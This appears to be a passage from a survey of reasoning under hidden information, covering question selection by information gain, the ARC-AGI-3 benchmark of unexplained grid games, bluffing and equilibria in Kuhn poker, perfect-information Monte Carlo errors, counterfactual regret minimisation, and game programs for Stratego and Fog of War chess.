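A model can misjudge which possibilities an answer rules out, so it helps to make them less probable instead of eliminating them. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-V3.2 on Twenty Questions, using 111 possible items. The model found the item in 57.7% of games when it chose questions by itself, and in 60.4% with an earlier planning method that permanently removed any item that seemed to conflict with an answer. CA-BED, which only lowers the item's probability, reached 82.9%. The earlier method reached 90.1%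 when it was changed to lower probabilities too, so in this game the gain came from that change rather than the rest of CA-BED's design. Both methods that lowered probabilities took about 13 questions per game, while the one that removed items took seven.

Calculating information gain during play is also slow. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) moved the calculation into training. A small Gemma 4 model practised Twenty Questions, and its reasoning was rewarded according to how much information each question was expected to provide about a fixed set of 200 animals. GPT-5 estimated how likely each answer was for each animal. The trained model took 39 seconds per game, compared with about 40 minutes for BED-LLM, and also improved at identifying plants, celebrities and countries.

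Kriz and colleagues trained another version on guessing diseases and tested it on simulated medical interviews. Diagnoses based on its questions were correct in 94.7% of skin cases, up from 90.5%, and in 90.2% of cases from other specialties, up from 84.8%. Each group had fewer than 100 cases, so these gains amount to only four or five more correct diagnoses in each. The training and test tasks were also more alike than those of Li and colleagues, which may be why only Kriz and colleagues found transfer.

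The choice of hypotheses still matters. When every hypothesis in training was a mammal, asking "Is it a mammal?" earned no reward. After training, the model did worse on other animals than it had before.

### Looking more than one step ahead

Expected information gain normally measures the value of only the next answer, and the rule for asking or shooting in Collaborative Battleship accounts for only one shot after that. On the small board, the centre is the most informative first shot, but as the previous section showed, starting with the middle squares of the edges finds the ship sooner on average. Grand and colleagues limited the rule to one step because exact planning over beliefs quickly requires too much computation.

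Looking further ahead helps most when one discovery makes another possible. Kriz and colleagues tested this with a diagnosis task in which some context reveals nothing about the disease by itself but makes later answers more useful. A model trained to value the next two answers learned to ask for the context first, and it identified far more diseases than one trained to value only the next answer. In ordinary Twenty Questions, where most good questions are useful immediately, looking further ahead brought smaller gains.

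Planning further ahead does not help if the starting probabilities are wrong. *Game of Thought* (2026) points out that methods based on information gain generally assume that the hidden item was picked uniformly at random. The computer-generated boards in Collaborative Battleship met this assumption, but a fleet hidden by an opponent may not.

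## What if the board is visible but the rules are not?

The Battleship programs described so far had to find the ships, but they already knew the rules. In other games, a player can see every square but lacks complete information because nobody has explained what the controls do or how to win.

### Unknown rules as hidden state

The methods for finding hidden ships also work here if we treat the rules as part of the state. Let θ stand for one complete set of rules, including the goal. The full state is then the pair (*s*, θ), where *s* is the visible board. θ stays fixed throughout the game, and the player never sees it directly. AI researchers call this model a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which is a special kind of POMDP. As in Harsanyi's treatment of unknown payoffs, chance makes an unseen move before play begins, in this case to pick the rules.

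If action *a* changes the board from *s* to *s*′, the new probability of θ is

*b*′(θ) = Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, θ) × *b*(θ) ÷ Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*).

This is the belief update for a POMDP, simplified because the board is visible and the rules never change.

Suppose a player knows that clicking on a block moves it to the right, but not how far. Under one candidate rule the block moves one square, and under the other it slides until something stops it. The board has a blue block with one empty square between it and a wall, and a green block with three.

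| Test move | If blocks move one square | If blocks slide until stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Click the blue block | Blue moves one square | Blue moves one square |
| Click the green block | Green moves one square | Green moves three squares |

If the two rules start out equally likely, clicking the blue block leaves them equally likely. Clicking the green block reveals which rule is correct, so its expected information gain is 1 bit.

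Suppose the player clicks the green block and then presses an undo button. The board looks as it did at the start, but the player now knows how the block moves. Say the goal is to park the block two squares to the right. If each click moves it one square, two clicks will do it. If a click makes it slide until it hits something, the player first has to put something in its way. A player who has forgotten what the click did can't tell which plan to follow, even though the whole board is in view.

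### An open-ended list of hypotheses

A Battleship player can in principle list every legal fleet placement, and the real one is certain to be on the list, but someone learning unknown rules has no such list. If the green block moves two squares, both candidate rules drop to zero probability and the formula divides zero by zero. The player then has to invent a new rule. Blocks might move two squares when there is room, or one square for every block on the board, and countless other rules would also fit.

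To learn the rules, an agent has to favour some possible rules over others from the start, such as those in which objects persist and a button works the same way everywhere. A grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours can show about 10⁴⁹³² different pictures, and a rule could in principle assign any next picture to each one. If the agent gave all these rules equal probability, seeing what a button did on one board would reveal nothing about what it does on any other.

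The agent also has to decide what the objects are. The rules of Battleship define a ship, but a player looking at an unexplained grid may not know whether a row of red cells is a wall, a timer or part of a larger shape. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into working out which objects and properties to track, and then finding how actions change them.

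### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests AI agents on 135 grid games whose rules are not explained. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and may include five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. The game waits for the player, so quick reactions don't matter.

Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what the goal is. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied instead on ideas that people are thought to share without special training, for example that objects persist, things can fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

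Some of the current state may be hidden too. When the foundation's testing software maps a game, it identifies each state by the visible grid and any hidden state. A player may therefore need memory to track the position as well as to learn the rules.

The foundation tested candidate games on members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game for the first time. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this threshold, so it does not mean that a typical person finishes them all.

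AI agents earn points for finishing levels in few actions, and thinking is free. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they took and uses the upper median as the human baseline, for example the third best of five. If the baseline is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent's score for the level is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 counts three times as much. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first level of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the second, and gets no further. Its score for the game is (1×1 + 2×0.25) ÷ 15 = 10%. The score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

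A score of 100% is well above the human average. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. The other 110 games are private and, according to the foundation, considerably harder.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

At the launch in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. The official tests initially let a model carry forward only the notes it wrote in its replies. ARC Prize later added a second setup that also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

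| Model | Date of result (2026) | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the Opus 5 score, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September scores, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the December scores. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

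The foundation also runs a competition for open-source programs that work offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

### Exploration, memory or rule inference?

Early programs made some progress by exploring, without much understanding. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program learned to predict which actions would change the picture and concentrated on those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up scored 6.71% by mapping which pictures led to which. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that both programs tried as many actions as they could so that they might reach a win by chance.

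ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found a different problem in 160 replays by two language models, both of which scored under 1%. Their most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out how it could help. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it could combine the two to copy a target picture. The analysts used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

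The models also treated new games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. Winning a level could also mislead them. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level depended on pushing shapes into place, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. GPT-5.5 more often generated the right hypothesis but kept generating others instead of acting on it.

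ARC Prize treated these mainly as failures to infer rules. When OpenAI examined attempts by a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that poor memory explained much of the trouble. The test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from its notes and a record of past moves. The software also discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures.

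When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in explaining its model's low score, but ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra support the explanation. With notes only, the model scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning kept, it scored over 98% at both settings. The extra thinking was apparently making up for what the model could not remember.

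Scores in the notes-only setup rose from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and December, so memory was not the only obstacle. Newer models may both write better notes and infer rules better, and the total scores don't distinguish between these improvements.

Some developers have tried to improve rule inference directly. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, a system in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program, checks it against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. This is much higher than OpenAI's 38.3%, but Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result.

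Success on public games may also reflect what developers already know about those games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes software from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. These results show that the model could read the grid well enough to play, but that help designed around a few games can carry over poorly to others.

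*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that took an approach similar to Schema's on games its developer could not see. The agent tests ideas with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code. The best version scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, but Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices, so the score does not show how much the files contributed.

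The games are simpler than many real situations. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals. One well-chosen test can therefore rule out a hypothesis, as with the green block. If actions sometimes failed at random, an agent would need to repeat its tests.

### When the effect is in another room

Text adventures, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands, can combine unknown rules with unseen places. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, the blogger derekjames tested language models on a homemade game with ten rooms. The player must find a handle, fit it to a crank in another room, and turn the crank to rotate a third room. That room has only two openings, and the player can pass through only when the openings line up with the neighbouring doorways. A diagram beside the crank shows which sides are open.

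The agents often assumed the crank changed the exits of the room they were in. Even when they connected the crank to the rotating room, they usually misread the diagram. A green mark on the south side meant the rotating room was open to the room south of it, but the agents looked for a new door leading south from where they were.

These agents had a detailed memory, a map and an inventory, and the software made them propose hypotheses, predict the result of each action and revise their ideas. They still failed to work out the mechanism, though some got through the rotating room by luck, and better record-keeping did not make up for their lack of a correct hypothesis. The post gives no success rates and covers only one game. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the models that now do best on ARC-AGI-3.

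## What changes when an opponent holds the hidden information?

When a computer places ships at random, their positions don't depend on how the player shoots. But an opponent can hide a ship where the player usually looks last, so the probability of each placement depends on what the opponent expects the player to do. A player's moves can also reveal what that player is hiding.

### When an opponent places the ship

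On the three-by-three board, firing at the four edge-middle squares finds a randomly placed two-square ship in 2.5 shots on average, because every placement covers exactly one of them. If an opponent places the ship instead, and knows that the player always fires at the top, left, right and bottom squares in that order, the opponent covers the bottom square and the player needs four shots every time.

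The player can prevent this by shuffling the order before each game. The edge-middle square that the ship covers is then equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, so its average position is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5 for every placement. The opponent gains nothing from knowing exactly how the player chooses.

| Shooting plan | Average shots to the first hit, ship placed at random | Average when the opponent knows the plan |
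|---|---|---|
| Likeliest square each time, ties in reading order | 2.67 | 5 |
| Edge-middle squares in a fixed order | 2.5 | 4 |
| Edge-middle squares in a random order | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A mixed strategy is a policy that deliberately randomises so that an opponent cannot predict it. An agent with a correct belief in a POMDP never needs one, because it can take an action with the highest expected value. Random moves helped the memoryless agents described earlier only because those agents could not remember what they had just done. An agent facing an opponent may have to randomise even if it has a perfect memory.

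The opponent should randomise too. Four ships fit around the empty centre without overlapping, like the sails of a pinwheel. If the opponent picks one of these four placements with equal probability, no shot can test more than one of them, so no search can average fewer than 2.5 shots. The player can guarantee an average of 2.5, and the opponent can stop the player from doing better. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

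The pinwheel never covers the centre, where a player who assumed random placement would fire first. A player who always picks the most likely square under that assumption needs 3.5 shots on average against the pinwheel, instead of 2.67. The player applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts from the wrong probabilities.

An equilibrium strategy protects a player but doesn't exploit a weak opponent. If the opponent always hides the ship in the same corner, a player who notices can hit it with the first shot, while a player who shoots in random order still needs 2.5 shots on average. But a player who relies on the opponent's habits becomes predictable too. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* gives the same reason for randomising in Fog of War chess, where an opponent could learn a fixed strategy from past games.

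### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

After the ships are in place, a Battleship player's shots don't have to reveal anything about that player's own fleet, but in poker every bet is evidence about the bettor's cards. The mathematician Harold Kuhn published a version of poker in 1950 small enough to solve by hand.

The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts in one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks (bets nothing) or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player can also check or bet. If both check, the player with the higher card wins. A player facing a bet either folds, losing the chip they put in, or calls by matching the bet. After a call, the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other.

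A player facing a bet should always call with the king and fold with the jack. The difficult decisions are how often to bluff by betting with the jack and how often to call with the queen.

Suppose the first player checks with the queen and the second player bets. The second player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack with probability *b*. The two cards were equally likely at the start, so the chance that the bet is a bluff is *b* ÷ (1 + *b*). Folding costs the first player one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for an average of

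2(*b* − 1) ÷ (1 + *b*).

This equals −1, the result of folding, when *b* = 1/3, which is the only bluffing rate at which neither player has a reason to change. If the second player bluffed less often, the first player should fold every queen, which would make bluffing profitable, and if the second player bluffed more often, the first player should call with every queen, which would make bluffing lose money.

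The same reasoning gives the rate at which the first player should call. Say that the first player always checks at the start, and calls a bet with the queen with probability *c*. A second player with the jack loses one chip by checking. A bluff loses two chips against the king, and against the queen it loses two if the first player calls and wins one otherwise. The average is

½ × (−2) + ½ × (1 − 3*c*),

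which equals −1 when *c* is also 1/3. The results for the six possible deals are then:

| First player's card | Second player's card | After the first player checks | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | The second player checks and wins | −1 |
| Jack | King | The second player bets and the first folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | The second player bluffs 1/3 of the time, and the first calls 1/3 of the bluffs | +2/3 |
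| Queen | King | The second player bets, and the first calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | The second player bluffs 1/3 of the time, and the first always calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | The second player checks and loses | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3. Each deal has a probability of 1/6, so the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gets the same value from a linear program. In other equilibrium strategies, the first player bluffs with the jack up to a third of the time, bets with the king three times as often as with the jack, and calls correspondingly more often with the queen, but the average loss is still 1/18 of a chip per hand.

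With the jack, the second player loses one chip on average whether or not they bluff. Bluffing still matters because it stops the first player from safely folding every queen. If the second player never bluffed but otherwise played the same way, an opponent who noticed could turn the second player's average gain of 1/18 into a loss of 1/18. Bluffing with every jack would increase that loss to 1/6.

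The first player also has information to hide. In the equilibrium shown in the table, the first player checks even with the king, so the check reveals nothing. Garrido-Merchán points out that this kind of concealment has no counterpart for a single agent. A single agent may give up some reward to gain information, but without an opponent it has no reason to give up reward to avoid revealing information.

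### The mistake of assuming everything will become visible

Programs play well when they can see everything, so one shortcut is to pretend that they can. In this method, called perfect information Monte Carlo (PIMC), the program deals out the unseen cards at random, consistent with what it has observed, and works out the best play as if all the cards were face up. It repeats this for many deals and chooses the move with the best average result.

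Suppose a player can either make a safe move that wins 60% of the time or guess which of two closed boxes holds a prize. The prize is equally likely to be in either box.

| Move | Value if the prize is visibly on the left | Value if the prize is visibly on the right | Average of the two | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Go on to the guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

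In each visible world, the player opens the correct box, so the program values the guess at 1 and prefers it to the safe move. But the real player cannot tell the two worlds apart and must use the same policy in both, so guessing wins only half the time. Examining more worlds does not help, because the program overvalues the guess in every one.

This error is called strategy fusion. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) explain in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* that Frank and Basin described it in 1998. It can happen without an opponent, as the boxes show. It also makes a program ignore the value of information, because if the program assumes it will see where the prize is, it has no reason to pay for a hint.

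*The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives an example from bridge, where the declarer plays both their own cards and their partner's face-up cards against two opponents whose cards are hidden. The declarer holds most of the high spades but not the queen, and can capture it by guessing which opponent has it. PIMC evaluates each deal with all the cards visible, so the guess is always right and the estimated chance of winning all four spade tricks is 100%. The actual chance is about 50%. A good player would first play other suits to learn how the spades are likely to be divided, but PIMC finds no benefit in this because its estimate is already 100%.

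Frank and Basin identified a second error, non-locality, in which the best choice at one point depends on what could have happened elsewhere in the game. Long and colleagues describe a case where an opponent who knows the hidden state could have won immediately in one of two possible worlds. If the opponent has not done so, the player must be in the other world, but PIMC still treats both as possible and guesses.

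Non-locality also affects planning. Cazenave and Ventos give an example with three possible worlds, in which the opponent knows which world is real and chooses between two branches. On the left, the player can follow plan A, which wins only in world 1, or plan B, which wins in worlds 2 and 3. On the right, the player can win only in world 1. Plan B looks better if the player considers only the left branch. But if the player adopts it, the opponent goes left in world 1 and right in the other two, and the player never wins. With plan A, the player wins in world 1 whichever way the opponent goes.

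Their program, αμ, therefore records the worlds in which each plan wins instead of averaging the results. It drops a plan only when another wins in all the same worlds and at least one other. Earlier, *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank et al., 1998) reported that sampling visible worlds solved 66% of a large set of bridge problems, while the best corrected method solved over 95% and exposed five errors in the expert book the problems came from. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) describes a simpler change, which delays the point at which the program treats the cards as visible. This helped most in games where strategy fusion did the most damage.

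αμ still assumes that the opponents can see all the cards. This is a cautious assumption, but it rules out bluffing, since nobody can bluff an opponent who sees everything.

### When the shortcut still works

Despite these flaws, PIMC plays skat and hearts well, and a bridge program that used it was said by 2001 to be about as strong as human experts. To explain why, Long and colleagues generated artificial games with different properties, 10,000 for each combination of properties, and compared PIMC with equilibrium play. PIMC did worst when the last few choices often decided who won. It evaluates earlier moves as if everything will be visible by then and the final choices will be correct, so it chooses those moves poorly.

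PIMC works better in real trick-taking games. Near the end of a game of skat or hearts, the remaining choices usually all lead to the same result, and each card played reduces the number of possible deals. Long and colleagues estimated that in games with these properties, PIMC would lose only about 0.1 points per game to an equilibrium player, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

In skat, researchers could also measure part of the loss directly. About 15% of games were still undecided with three tricks to go, and PIMC lost 0.42 tournament points per undecided game compared with a near-equilibrium solution. The loss over a 180-deal tournament is about 11 points, which is tiny compared with the typical variation of 778 points from luck and other causes. The measurement doesn't cover mistakes earlier in the game, because a whole game of skat, with more than 10¹⁴ information sets per deal,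 was too large to solve.

Poker is much less suited to PIMC, because nobody reveals a card until the end and the last decision often matters. Long and colleagues tested PIMC as the second player in Kuhn poker. It earned the full 1/18 of a chip per hand against an equilibrium opponent, but lost 1/6 of a chip per hand against one that exploited its patterns of play.

This loss follows from how PIMC chooses its moves. It never bluffs with the jack, because in every world it examines the opponent can see the jack and will call. When it has the queen and faces a bet, it treats the jack and the king as equally likely, so it expects to break even by calling and to lose a chip by folding. It therefore always calls, even if the opponent bets only with the king. Equilibrium opponents don't exploit these mistakes, so a program can look perfect against one and still be easy to beat. The loss of 0.1 points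 that Long and colleagues estimated for skat and hearts was also against an equilibrium player, and a player who studied the program's mistakes might win more.

### Why a position has no value of its own

In chess, a player can give every position a value and move to the best one. With hidden information, this can fail even in a game where each player moves only once. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a version of rock paper scissors in which the stakes rise from one point to two if either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

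Against that strategy, all three choices are worth 0. Rock, for example, loses one point to paper 40% of the time and wins two points from scissors 20% of the time. A program that looked one move ahead would therefore find three positions worth 0 and have no way to work out the 40-40-20 split. It might play rock every time, but then the opponent would switch to paper and rock would be worth −1, because the value of a choice depends on how often the player makes it.

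What an opponent is likely to hold depends partly on their earlier choices. In Kuhn poker, a second player who has the queen and sees a check should think a king more likely if the first player usually checks with it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) adds that it matters what players would have done in situations that never arose. A bet signals strength only if the same player would have checked with most weak cards. A program therefore has to choose a policy for every card its opponent might think it holds, including those it knows it does not have.

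### Learning from regret

One way to find an equilibrium is to let a program play against itself and learn from regret. The regret for an action is how much more the program would have earned by always taking that action instead of following the strategies it used. Regret matching then plays each action in proportion to its regret so far:

*σ*ₜ₊₁(*I*, *a*) = *R*⁺ₜ(*I*, *a*) ÷ Σ_b *R*⁺ₜ(*I*, *b*).

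Here *σ*ₜ₊₁(*I*, *a*) is the probability of taking action *a* in information set *I* in the next round, and *R*⁺ₜ is the total regret after *t* rounds, with negative values counted as 0. The sum covers every available action *b*. If no action has positive regret, the program chooses at random.

Garrido-Merchán works through ordinary rock paper scissors against an opponent who always plays rock:

1. The program starts by giving each action a probability of 1/3, which earns 0 on average. Paper would have earned 1 and scissors −1, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and −1.
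2. Only paper has positive regret, so the program plays paper and wins. The total regrets become −1, 1 and −3.
3. Paper is still the only action with positive regret, so the program keeps playing it. After 1,000 rounds, paper has an average probability of 99.93%.

When two such programs play each other, their current strategies keep cycling because each responds to the other's latest choice, but their average strategies stabilize. After 20,000 rounds in Garrido-Merchán's example, the average probabilities were 33.4%, 32.9% and 33.7%, close to the equilibrium of one third each.

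Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, extends this to games with many decisions. It keeps separate regrets for every information set, such as "I have the queen, I checked, and my opponent bet". In Kuhn poker, each of the two players has six information sets with two options at each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 complete plans per player. CFR can adjust the six decisions without comparing all 64 plans.

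The word "counterfactual" refers to how CFR weights the possible situations within an information set. According to *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018), CFR calculates the expected payoff as if the player had tried to reach that information set, so only chance and the opponent's strategy affect the weights. When the program holds the queen and faces a bet, it gives the jack more weight if the opponent often bluffs. The weights change as the opponent's strategy changes from round to round, so CFR avoids PIMC's mistake of treating the two cards as equally likely.

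According to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), a player's total regret cannot exceed the sum of the regrets at each information set. Reducing regret at each decision therefore improves the whole strategy, and in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies approach an equilibrium. The guaranteed maximum error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds, though counterfactual regret minimization usually converges faster in practice.

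### Public beliefs

Basic CFR goes through the whole game. To look only a few moves ahead, as a chess program does, a program needs something whose value it can estimate where it stops. Brown and colleagues explain what that could be by imagining a card game with a referee.

Each player receives one of 52 cards, which only the referee can see. On each turn, the player announces the probability that they would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the actual card. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card in each player's hand. No player has private information, yet the game is strategically the same as the ordinary one, where players see their own cards, provided that the players in the ordinary game all know each other's policies.

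The position in the referee's game is a public belief state, which consists of all public events so far and the probabilities that someone who saw only those events would give to each player's private information. In Kuhn poker, suppose everyone knows that the first player always checks with the jack or the queen and checks two thirds of the time with the king. Garrido-Merchán calculates that after a check, the first player has the jack with probability 37.5%, the queen with 37.5% and the king with 25%. A second player who holds the queen knows the first player doesn't have it, so the probabilities become 60% for the jack and 40% for the king. If the first player always checked with every card, the second player would give the jack and the king 50% each.

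Brown and colleagues show that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, every public belief state has a single value, just as a chess position does. A program can therefore look ahead again, but the positions are far more complicated. In the 52-card game, each position includes 104 probabilities, and each "move" is a list of 156 probabilities, one for every action with every card. A real opponent also doesn't announce a policy, so the program has to assume one, and its beliefs about the opponent's cards may be wrong.

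### What everyone knows that everyone knows

A program that reasons this way also has to consider situations that its own information rules out. If the first player in Kuhn poker has the queen and the second has the king, the first player knows only that the second has either the jack or the king. But a second player with the jack would think the first might have the king, and a first player with the king would think the second might have the queen. Continuing this chain brings in all six deals, although the first player considers only two of them possible.

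These six deals form the common-knowledge set. This is the smallest set of histories, or possible courses of play, for which everyone knows that it contains the real one, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Just after both players place their ships in Battleship, each player's information set contains tens of billions of possible enemy placements, and the common-knowledge set contains every pair of placements, about 10²¹ in total.

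Many methods for looking ahead with hidden information have to list the common-knowledge set or reason about it in some other way. In two-player Texas hold'em poker, this set contains at most about 1.6 million combinations of private cards, which fit easily in a computer's memory. In Fog of War chess, a player's information set often contains a million positions, and the common-knowledge set can contain 10¹⁸. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* gives an example of two positions that look unrelated but belong to the same common-knowledge set, after only two moves by each side. Connecting them takes nine levels of reasoning of the form "I think that you think".

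## How did programs come to beat the best humans at games with hidden information?

In 2017, two programs, DeepStack and Libratus, beat professional players at heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em poker. Both reasoned about every hand a player could hold, which was practical because there are only 1,326. In Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, each player can arrange their pieces in more than 10³³ ways. DeepNash, a 2022 program from DeepMind, learned Stratego by playing against itself. It did not look ahead during a game, and it remained weaker than the best humans. Two later programs that did look ahead, Obscuro in Fog of War chess and Ataraxos in Stratego, beat the strongest human players.

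### Why the poker methods did not carry over

The paper *DeepStack* notes that earlier successes in games relied on perfect information, which lets a program search from the current position alone. The poker programs DeepStack and Libratus searched from positions that also included a probability for every hand a player might hold. DeepStack recalculated its strategy at each decision and used a neural network to estimate values where its lookahead stopped. Libratus first solved a simplified version of the whole game, then solved the part it had reached in more detail as the hand went on.

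The computation these methods need grows with the number of things a player might be hiding. Sokota and colleagues therefore consider them usable only when that number is small, as in Texas hold'em.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a ten-by-ten board. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal what the pieces are, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag.

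DeepNash trained with a method called Regularized Nash Dynamics, which Physics Today describes as a cycle of three steps. The method first changes the game's rewards to penalize players for straying from a reference strategy. The program then learns until its strategy settles, and that strategy becomes the next reference. This stops the program from cycling through the same strategies, as learning can in rock paper scissors.

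According to DeepMind (2022), DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, which the company called the world's biggest online Stratego platform. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 games there, but Sokota and colleagues point out that most players had already left Gravon and that the opponents were far from the top human level. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

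### Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm (2026) presented Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, at the machine learning conference ICLR. Players see only part of the board and win by capturing the king. Nobody announces check, so a player can lose to an attack from a piece they never saw.

As *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* explains, Obscuro chooses each move in five steps:

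1. It updates a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. The list usually has fewer than a million entries, and it averaged about 17,000 over a sample of 1,000 games.
2. It takes the useful part of the game tree that it built on its previous move. If the tree contains fewer than 256 of the positions that are now possible, Obscuro adds more from the list at random. This gives it a limited game to analyse, called a subgame.
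3. It calculates an approximate equilibrium of the subgame, using a fast variant of counterfactual regret minimisation.
4. It extends the tree along lines that the players might choose, and the chess engine Stockfish 14 evaluates the new positions. Steps 3 and 4 run at the same time until the time limit.
5. It picks a move from the resulting strategy, choosing at random among at most three moves.

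To decide where to extend the tree, Obscuro lets one player follow the current strategy while the other also tries different moves, then swaps the roles, so it never has to examine a position that both players would avoid. With five seconds per move, the tree grew to about a million nodes and reached an average depth of 10.7 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

Obscuro uses Stockfish to evaluate the positions at the end of its lookahead, and Stockfish assumes that both players can see the whole board. This is the same false assumption that the card programs in the previous section make, but Obscuro makes it only at that final step. Before then, its simulated players have to choose without seeing what is hidden, so they can bluff. In one game, Obscuro captured a defended piece with a bishop. The opponent's queen could have recaptured, but the opponent did not know whether Obscuro's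 queen was protecting the bishop.

### How well Obscuro played

In its first test against humans, Obscuro played opponents with Fog of War ratings between 1450 and 2006 on Chess.com. Each player had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 of the 117 games because of disconnections or because opponents left early or were clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100 games and lost three.

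They then invited the top-ranked player, rated 2318, to a match of 20 games over two days. The player could study the first ten games overnight. Obscuro won 16 and lost four. A result this lopsided would be unlikely between equal players (*p* = 0.0118), but 20 games give only a rough estimate of Obscuro's advantage. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of winning a game runs from about 56% to 94%.

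Obscuro also scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program, counting draws as half a win. To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and Sandholm changed one part at a time and had the full program play against the changed version:

| Change to the program | Full program's score against it |
|---|---|
| A simple count of material and visible squares replaces Stockfish's evaluation | 81.9% |
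| The program may choose among more than three moves | 70.2% |
| The program keeps its old strategy in situations it knows are not real | 58.0% |
| Both players try different moves when the tree grows | 53.3% |
| The program gives all the opponent's possible situations equal weight | 53.3% |

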